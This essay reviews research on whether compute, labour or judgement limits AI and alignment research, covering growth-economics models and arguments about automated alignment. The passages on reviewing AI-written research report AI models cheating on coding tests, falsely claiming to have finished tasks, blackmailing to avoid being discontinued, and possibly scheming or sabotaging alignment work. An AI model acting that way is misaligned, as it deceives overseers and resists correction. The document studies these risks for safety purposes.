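So far, "idea" has meant a proposal that somebody can test, which is an input to research. Growth economists use the word for the output of research, which they usually measure by improvements in things such as crop yields or the density of computer chips.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses "ideas" in the economists' sense and defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produced it. For example, chip density has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by a similar factor.

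In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the cases they examined, including crops, medicines and individual firms. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s but the growth rate had not risen, and research productivity was halving about every 13 years. They conceded that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

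Chip engineers could have more proposals than ever and still need far more work to get the next doubling, so this finding doesn't show that scientists are short of proposals. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending rose. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, while the growth that patents didn't account for declined. A patent can cover something trivial, but a patent count is a closer measure of proposals than a growth rate is.

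Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research often pays off much later. Even so, Clancy's review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what the data show. Even if each step takes more work, progress can stay steady or speed up as long as the inputs grow fast enough. Inputs to AI research have been growing very fast, so it matters a lot what happens if AI multiplies the labour while compute stays fixed.

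### A formula with two inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the pace at which AI algorithms improve. In slightly different notation, their model is

pace = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*F* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The quality of the algorithms so far |
| φ | How past progress affects further progress (below 1, each further percentage gain gets harder) |
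| *F* | Total research effort |
| λ | The loss from many people working in parallel (1 means no loss) |
| θ | A constant that sets the scale |
| *K* | Compute used for research |
| *L* | Cognitive labour, human or AI |
| α | The weight on compute, between 0 and 1 |
| ρ | How easily labour and compute replace each other |

Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative), they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of research. At σ = 0, extra labour without extra compute adds nothing.

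Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, ρ is −0.2, and a laboratory gets ten times the labour with the same compute. The labour term becomes 10^−0.2, or 0.63, while the compute term stays at 1. Their average is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives about 2.8, so research goes about 2.8 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 0.5^−5, or 32. The table gives the pace for three values of ρ, ignoring any loss from parallel work and any change in *A*.

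| Labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The formula has no separate term for good ideas. Proposing experiments, coding them and judging the results all count as labour. But a better idea also saves compute, because the laboratory runs fewer experiments for each success. If one experiment in five works instead of one in ten, the same processors produce twice as many successes, as if *K* had doubled. With ten times the labour, the pace then rises from 2.8 to 4.2, and the ceiling rises from 32 to 64. (The gain is larger if we also count the labour that would have gone into the extra failures.)

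Better ideas can raise that ceiling, and so can better choices between ideas, but more labour or more proposals of the same quality can't. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this kind of improvement when they found a saving in computing time for Claude Opus 5.5.

AI labour also uses compute. According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI chart shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. If a company runs its agents on processors that could have run experiments, *L* goes up partly because *K* goes down, and the gain is smaller than the table suggests.

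### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions won't. σ is the slope of the relationship between relative prices and compute per researcher.

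The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Measured this way, σ was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. If the two are weighted equally, ten times the labour would make research about 4.6 times as fast, and adding more labour would keep speeding it up without limit.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, which replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. They did this because an experiment on a model the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about how to build GPT-5. In this version they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

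The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run would then cost ten times as much as before. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute, it seems in the first version to be buying more because compute is cheaper, and in the second to be paying more for experiments it can't do without.

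Neither estimate is strong. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. These two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

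An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed the same every year, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could invalidate the second estimate, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

They also say that their checks all gave qualitatively similar results, which slightly overstates how well the first version held up. When they calculated compute prices differently, its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. In practice this would hardly matter, since with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times the present pace. But an estimate that changes this much with one price series is unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

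### The dispute over a hard limit

Most of this work is about whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. If compute tightly limits the pace of research, AI can't speed up this progress much. The same limit would restrict how much AI-written ideas could help any research that needs a lot of compute.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to a version of this objection from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch pointed to an estimate that σ is about 0.7 in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4. With equal weights, AI research could then go at most about six times as fast as it does now. Estimates for other parts of the economy give ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

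Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and applying them here means extrapolating over many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Over longer periods, people also find new ways of working that make better use of whichever input is plentiful.

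Forethought argues that the number of experiments, which is what researchers need, would keep rising as algorithms improve, even if nobody bought more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same processors.

One objection is that researchers need experiments near the frontier, which get bigger as the frontier moves. Forethought answers that small experiments may be enough, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. This is a good argument against compute being a rigid limit on progress, but a weaker one against it being a partial limit, because the leading companies' headcounts were doubling or tripling each year at the end of that period, which could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

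Some evidence also suggests that small experiments miss many improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others which found that, in the first stage of training, algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. If many of the best improvements only help large models, researchers who test on small ones will discard them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies' choices could partly explain the difference, since companies whose models were growing had good reason to look for methods that suit large models. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for and found other methods.

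Forethought also argues that a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible, because unlimited intelligence could do so much to design better experiments and stop bad ones early. This is an intuition about the point in dispute, though conversations with AI researchers informed it.

Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range compute makes little difference until labour has grown enormously. The table above suggests compute may matter more than this, since a thousand times the labour multiplies the pace by 31.6 if ρ is 0 but by only 10.4 if ρ is −0.2.

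The weight on compute also matters, though Forethought considers it less important and assumes 0.5 throughout. If companies spend sensibly, the weight should be close to compute's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would put the weight on everything else nearer to two-thirds. With that weight and ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling drops from 32 to about 8, and ten times the labour gives 1.9 times the pace.

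### Why a survey won't be enough

To get better data, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and see how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper options. One is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

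The survey would be useful for ruling out extremes. For example, if a manager says that twice the researchers would add nothing, that implies σ is zero. The survey would be much less useful for values in between, because no manager can guess next year's progress to within a few percentage points. With equal weights, doubling the labour gives 1.33 times the pace if ρ is −1, 1.40 times if ρ is −0.2, and 1.47 times if Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right. Yet however much labour is added, the pace can't exceed 2 times in the first case or 32 times in the second, while the third has no limit. To tell these cases apart, the experiments would need to change labour by a factor of ten or more, which is only practical with AI labour.

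### The feedback loop at present

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking a narrower question. They want to know whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model, it would if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

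They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Using this index, they estimate the third quantity at about 6.5. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

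To see how close that is, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI assistance had no clear effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

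The 9% is probably too high, because labour is only one input to research and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, that would be only about 4% per point. But the 15% threshold could also be too high. Their review includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. They also expect that the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current gain.

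In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration (METR, 2026). Their caution seems right. The calculation is more useful as a list of what to measure than as evidence that the loop is weak.

### Where the researchers' time went

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides more direct evidence. Contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each step. The Decoder reports that both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, and that the contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

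The contributors may have decided quickly what to try, like Leike's team when it relied on taste, but the work that followed from those decisions took up most of their working hours. If more than half of the time goes on failures, somebody who never picked a bad idea would work more than twice as fast, although nobody could be that good. Two people's recollections are weak evidence, and the failures probably taught them something about what to try next.

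METR also gave the task to six AI models, starting from an already well-optimised version. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. Spending more on the robot doesn't help much once the low branches are bare. The models were allowed to spend up to $10,000, so they seem to have been limited by a lack of good ideas, or an inability to recognise them, rather than by the budget.

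### Small and large experiments in alignment

All these estimates come from research that makes AI more capable. How they apply to alignment research depends on how large the experiments have to be.

Much of the alignment work described so far uses small models. Compute for half-hour training runs like those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents would be a small part of the cost of a human-run project. If compute has a weight of 0.1, for illustration, and ρ is still −0.2, ten times the labour gives 7.5 times the pace, and the ceiling is too high to matter. A laboratory could also rent more processors. This work is much more likely to be short of labour and good ideas than of compute.

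Suppose instead that each experiment requires training a leading model, and compute has a weight of 0.9. Ten times the labour then multiplies the pace by 1.2, and unlimited labour multiplies it by only 1.7. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas, was closer to this situation. Access to models can limit research as much as cost does. For example, only Anthropic could have let Claude Sonnet 5 practise on an unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

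In the second case, better ideas are worth more than extra labour because they reduce the number of large training runs needed for a success. But somebody has to judge a proposal before it takes up a company's largest cluster for a week, and the judges in the TASTE study were not good at judging proposals in advance.

Many projects fall in between, with a search on small models followed by a test on a large one. Whitfill and Wu's second model uses *x* to measure how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run gives accurate results about the frontier, then *x* is 1,000, and the compute for one frontier-scale test is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as fixed, because a fixed value doesn't change their estimate of σ.

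In alignment, *x* probably varies a lot from one problem to another. Chen and colleagues' fixes carried over to somewhat larger models, but Wen and colleagues' method for weak-to-strong supervision made no measurable difference on Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers can't use a small model to study a failure that appears only in very capable ones, unless they can produce something similar in the small model. They try to do this by deliberately training small models to misbehave. When it works, cheap labour and a large supply of ideas can help with a problem that was previously limited by compute.

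## The argument that judgement limits alignment research

When researchers train a small model to misbehave, they have to judge what the results imply about a much larger model that wasn't trained to misbehave. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, the UK AISI paper that influenced Chen, Wen and Kirchner's choice of problems, argues that AI agents could get such judgements wrong without anyone noticing, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

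The paper makes an argument and contains no experiments. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of models in which each one helps people to align the next, much as in Leike's plan. At every step, somebody has to estimate how likely the new model is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to align its successor. An error at one step can therefore affect all the later ones.

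The paper is about research that looks convincing but is wrong. The plan could also fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. In the second case, people would at least know they had failed.

### Questions without a reliable score

Bowkis and colleagues worry about research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people tend to judge badly. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, do have clear criteria. Others don't, but people can still judge some of those easily. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know.

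They think alignment has many such tasks. Researchers want to know how a very capable model would behave if it could do serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much each one reveals. The automated researchers' success on ten scored alignment failures doesn't show that they can make these judgements. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

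Tasks with a score also involve small judgements. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous answer. A comment under *Alignment is not solved* objects that researchers make such judgements throughout the research process, so checking them all would be impractical. Leike replied that most of them arguably don't matter much. He is probably right, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones matter. In the same reply, he called models' performance on tasks without clear criteria one of the biggest weak points in automated alignment.

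### Errors that survive review

Developers train models partly on human approval. If reviewers reliably notice one kind of error and miss another, this training discourages the first kind and may encourage the second. The remaining errors will therefore tend to be ones people miss.

Suppose a model's drafts contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. After more training, the drafts contain 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, so reviewers find 13 and miss 37. The model makes half as many errors and its work seems much better to the reviewers, but they miss more errors than before. These numbers are invented, and with a different mix of errors the training would reduce the number missed.

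Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons why reviewers might miss AI errors. Agents may make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more work than anyone has time to read carefully, and more capable agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

Today's models make plenty of errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. But they concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so these figures don't show that reviewers believe the models' misleading claims.

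### Ten studies with one assumption

People can draw too strong a conclusion from research even if most of it is sound. Suppose several studies each find that a new model is safe, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one correct study would be enough to establish the result. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong falls by a factor of ten with each new study.

Now suppose that all the studies rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they are all wrong. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong, so it looks no less reliable when read alone.

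| Number of studies | Chance all are wrong, errors independent | Chance all are wrong, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

When the studies share an assumption, the last seven add almost nothing. Testing the assumption itself would be far more useful, because halving the chance that it is false would also halve the remaining risk, but researchers can only test it once someone has noticed it.

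Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case without numbers, in which ten papers depend on the same theory of how models behave. They expect AI research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because copies of one model share their weights and training. In the Meta study of benchmark design, for example, five AI judges, all copies of the model that had written a sample task, missed that the task tested the wrong skill. This is only one case, but we should expect this kind of failure when the author and the reviewers share a blind spot.

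Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique for examining a model's internal workings. Others could appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. People could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but they would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

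The size of the problem depends on the 5% chance that the shared assumption is false. If that chance were one in a million, ten agreeing studies would be very reassuring. A few per cent is plausible, because alignment is a young field whose researchers disagree about basic questions, but the paper doesn't estimate the figure.

Other sciences recover from false assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on correcting mistakes later, because a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

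This applies to models that could do irreversible harm. With weaker models, correcting failures after they appear has worked well enough. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that most earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued, and that fairly simple additions to Claude's training brought the rate to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Nobody knows how long researchers will be able to keep learning from failures in this way.

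### What the field lacks

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, more proposals won't help much unless people can judge what the results mean. Others think something else holds the field back, and not all of them think ideas are plentiful.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, argues that structural barriers hold back alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises the assumption that alignment research will speed up as models become more capable, which has led some forecasters to expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. On the paper's view, good ideas aren't especially scarce. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to fit this diagnosis, since it reportedly had ideas but couldn't get the processors to test them. A more capable model would not have changed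 the company's decision about who got the processors.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the difficulty was validation, because an AI system can easily produce many ideas but must then tell the good ones from the bad.

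One PhD student said this might be hard for a model to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. The interviews are useful for arguments like this, but they can't establish what the bottleneck is. Only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part, the questions were about AI research in general, and models have improved a lot since.

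Africa, whose diagnosis is that alignment lacks precise questions, sorts research into four categories:

- **Specified work**, such as running a known test on a new model. In March 2026 he expected AI to automate nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months.
- **Open-ended technical work**, such as adapting a known method to a new problem.
- **Formalisation**, which turns a vague concern into a question that somebody can work on.
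- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding which threats or research directions matter most.

He thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck on formalisation. For example, researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", roughly the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. To test for it, they have to define the term precisely enough to be confident that a test measures the right thing. Researchers also talk about a model's persona without agreeing whether it is a cluster in the model's internal activity, a hidden variable behind its behaviour or something else.

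Africa expects AI to make researchers perhaps twice as productive at formalisation, but not to transform the work within 18 months. He admits he has little quantitative evidence for this category. His essay isn't independent support for the AISI paper, because he works at AISI and reviewed a draft of the paper. His diagnosis is still useful because it identifies a kind of idea that might be scarce.

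### Ideas for methods and ideas that frame a problem

Some ideas, such as inoculation prompting, propose a solution to a problem that researchers have already defined. Nearly all the methods that Anthropic's agents tried were of this kind. Other ideas define the problem itself. Weak-to-strong supervision, for example, turned a general worry about supervising more capable AI into a specific problem that later researchers, and eventually nine copies of Claude, could work on.

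A framing idea of this kind can make hundreds of method ideas useful. Agents can propose and test methods with little effort, so a shortage of them is easy to relieve, but without a good framing nobody can tell which ones succeeded. If Africa's diagnosis is right, good ideas are scarce after all, specifically ideas about what to ask. The AISI paper also calls for ideas of this kind. It wants new ways to break a hard judgement into easier ones and recombine the answers, because existing methods don't handle evidence with shared assumptions.

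Current AI systems don't seem to produce many framing ideas. New research questions were rare among the AI ideas in Tang and Yang's study, though the models started from published papers, which may have made them more likely to keep the existing questions.

A good framing is also hard to recognise. One reader of *Alignment is not solved* objected that PGR can be calculated but doesn't capture the difficult part of supervising superhuman AI. More experiments measured by PGR can't settle that objection, because it is about whether PGR measures the right thing.

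Africa's own example leaves it unclear whether researchers lack ideas or judgement. He suggests asking a model for 20 possible formalisations, from which a person picks the best. The researcher lacks judgement if the right one is usually on the list, and lacks the idea if it usually isn't. Someone could test this by taking a concern that researchers have since made precise and giving the original vague version to a model whose training data ends before the answer appeared. Bowkis and colleagues recommend drawing tests from completed research of this kind because the results are already known.

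### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) is more hopeful. He divides research by how people can check it. In some work, researchers try to improve a single measured number. Much empirical alignment research has no such number, but people can test an interpretation with further experiments, as in biology or physics. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, at least until it is too late for the check to be useful.

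People have a good record of judging experimental science but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of top human experts without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

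One of his examples uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty. Suppose people can check answers at the first two levels but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third.

The weakness is that a model could learn either to be right or to look right to the people checking. Both would produce the same answers at the first two levels, where people check well, but different answers at the third, so success at the second level can't show which one the model learned. Researchers could partly get around this by using checkers who know less physics, then asking experts whether the model had fooled the checkers. That would be useful evidence, but researchers would still have to judge whether the result applied to questions that no expert can answer.

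Carlsmith also argues that people can evaluate the process behind a piece of research as well as the result. We trust a colleague's work partly because we have reason to think they are trying to get it right. Evidence that an AI system is trying to get it right could come from its behaviour on other tasks or from examining its internal workings.

Evaluating the process helps when nobody can check the output directly, but it doesn't remove the problem of shared assumptions. If one model wrote all ten studies, they all depend on the assumption that this model does honest, competent research. Evidence for that assumption makes all ten more credible, but if the evidence is misleading, all ten may be wrong.

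Carlsmith's proposal to start with experiments still seems right, because agents would work where people can check them best, and some of the results should improve the checking. But the first step still requires judgement. Carlsmith accepts that even the safety case for the first automated researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He thinks people can do this without much help from AI, but the AISI paper gives reasons to doubt that they will do it well.

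### Human research has the same faults

People also write flawed papers, share assumptions and approve bad work. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced safety researchers agree on the better of two proposals only 77% of the time, even when they have discussed the proposals and feel confident. If people have made progress despite these problems, perhaps research done by AI doesn't need to meet a higher standard.

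Bowkis and colleagues concede most of this. They write that human alignment research also contains errors, and that at any time most of the field's work could be wrong without anyone being able to tell. But they argue that automation makes the problem worse, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

The argument from shared training seems the strongest, because researchers in different institutions might at least make different mistakes. The argument from unfamiliar mistakes is less one-sided, because if AI systems and people miss different errors, they should be good at checking each other. For example, if each independently misses 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. This advantage shrinks if developers train models to satisfy human reviewers, because the errors that remain will increasingly be ones that humans miss.

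Ten AI studies that share an assumption are no worse than no studies, as long as nobody counts them as ten independent results. People may trust AI research less. A company might treat a million AI papers like a few thousand human ones, and the main harm would then be lost productivity.

This is a good answer to the claim that automation will lead to disaster, since people don't have to find every error if they know that errors are common. But it also supports the claim that judgement limits research, because extra work doesn't help readers much if they discount it heavily. Readers also have to know how much to discount it, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to discount it too little.

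Leike has suggested asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would catch lucky scores, coding mistakes and some exaggerated claims. These problems are common enough to make replication worthwhile, but it wouldn't catch a false assumption that the replications share with the original. In the example above, if agents repeated all ten studies a hundred times, the risk would still be 5%.

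The comment about pervasive judgements also raised the problem of shared errors, and Leike agreed in his reply that these were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice recurring mistakes and change the agents' instructions. This should work for mistakes that people can recognise, but it gives no warning of the ones they can't.

### Whether reviewers would notice

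Most of these disagreements depend on how many errors in AI-written alignment research get past careful human reviewers, which researchers could measure. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers flawed outputs, or a flawed model, without telling them about the flaws. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, we would have little reason to expect them to find subtler ones. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar approach might.

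Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them using its own agents. This would show which review methods catch the most errors and which kinds of error get through. The hidden errors would have to resemble those that agents make by accident, which is hard to arrange because nobody has a list of the accidental errors that reviewers miss. A separate trial could have different groups review the same AI-written papers and then run the experiments needed to settle their disagreements. It would miss any error that all the groups shared, but it would show how much one group overlooks that another can find.

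## How AI research help shifts the balance between safety and capability

How much time alignment researchers have for careful review depends partly on how fast AI speeds up capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. If AI agents help both fields equally, the balance between them stays the same. If agents help capability research more, less alignment research will be done by the time models reach each new level of capability.

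In 2024 Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, complained in *LLMs for Alignment Research* that AI was already helping capability research more than safety research. He found models useful for programming, because he could keep pointing out mistakes until the code worked. But when he discussed technical alignment with them, he wrote, "I just get garbage". They enthusiastically agreed with whatever he said and repeated it back to him, and when they attempted structured reasoning, it was usually wrong.

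The difference puzzled him, because both tasks turn an informal description into something formal, either a program or a set of axioms. He thought scarce training data and greater difficulty might explain part of it. Feedback probably explains some of the rest, because a programmer can run a program and see it fail, but axioms can be consistent and still miss the concept they were meant to capture.

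Demski had no systematic tests, and most of his experience was with models older than Claude 3. He also admitted that he might be worse at programming than at safety research, which would make the same quality of help look better in programming.

Demski's complaint is now out of date for experimental alignment work. Claude agents have beaten safety researchers' untested proposals on several alignment failures that are scored automatically. There is much less evidence about the conceptual work he does.

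Demski proposed that developers make their models, including those they sell to the public, more useful for safety research than for capability research. He wanted engineers to work with safety researchers who already had their own approach to alignment to build tools, so that the researchers could correct a model's specific mistakes. He was wary of making an automated alignment researcher the goal, because a field whose main plan is to automate itself may have little research to automate.

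### How one tool can help two fields unequally

Suppose that AI speeds up most research tasks but leaves some at human speed, such as deciding what a result means. Assume that these slow tasks take up 40% of the work in alignment research and 20% in capability research. Both shares are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If *h* is the slow share and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then

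pace = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

| How much faster AI makes the other tasks | Alignment research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 5 |

The gap between how much AI helps safety research and how much it helps capability research is small at first and widens as AI improves. So if a survey found that AI helps both fields about equally today, that would be weak evidence that it will continue to.

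If we reverse the assumed shares, alignment research can reach at most 5 times its present pace, and capability research only 2.5 times. The conclusion depends on which field has the larger share of work that AI can't speed up. That might be capability research, because it also has to wait for large training runs. If these runs added 30 percentage points to its original slow share, its limit would fall to 2 times the present pace, below the original 2.5 for alignment.

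The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Both safety and capability researchers need code reviewed, so this limit doesn't obviously favour either.

The example also suggests that adding people would help alignment catch up. Once the slow tasks dominate, giving alignment teams more agents achieves very little, but more people can still help. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the workweeks its staff documented on safety and alignment had risen 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The rise came from new hires and from existing researchers who moved into safety work. This is encouraging, but the percentage doesn't show how large the safety effort is compared with the rest of OpenAI's work.

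### Why capability research may speed up first

Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, and in the other, they help keep people safe through work such as alignment research, risk assessment and governance. A company's most powerful model must stay within the range of capability that the company knows how to make safe. The safety loop can achieve this by extending that range or by slowing the capability loop.

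Capability researchers tend to get clearer feedback than alignment researchers. They can often see whether a training run took less time or a benchmark score went up, while much of alignment research is hard to check. Companies also have a commercial reason to automate the work that improves their products, and models have more published papers and code on capabilities to learn from.

Mistakes in capability research are usually easier to recover from than mistakes in alignment research. If an agent cheats on a capability task and the resulting model is bad, the researchers have wasted some money and can start again. But there may be no second attempt if a company relies on an agent's flawed alignment research and deploys a model that is working against it. Alignment researchers therefore have reason to check more of the agents' work, so more of the research stays at human speed. A model with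 hidden aims would also have more reason to sabotage alignment research than capability research.

One informal forecast compared how easily AI could speed up safety and capability research. Its author rated five areas of each on seven factors, including the quality of feedback and the need for compute, and combined these ratings with those of three language models. On a scale of 1 to 10, where higher means easier to speed up, capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Building software for agents scored highest and alignment theory lowest. But interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control (methods for limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) scored higher than improving pre-training algorithms, which takes a lot of compute.

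The forecast gave the most weight to feedback and compute, but these almost cancel out because it rated capability research as gaining about as much from better feedback as safety research gains from needing less compute. Most of the remaining gap comes from its ratings for how much creativity the work needs, the risk of sabotage, and companies' incentives. Giving compute more than twice as much weight would put safety research ahead. The author spent about a week on the forecast and was very unsure of the weights, so it is best read as a list of what the answer depends on.

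### Why safety research might keep up

The compute rating reflects a real advantage, since many alignment experiments need little compute. Carlsmith also points out that researchers can repeat them quickly and have complete access to the inside of the model they are studying, which is more than biologists and neuroscientists have with the systems they study.

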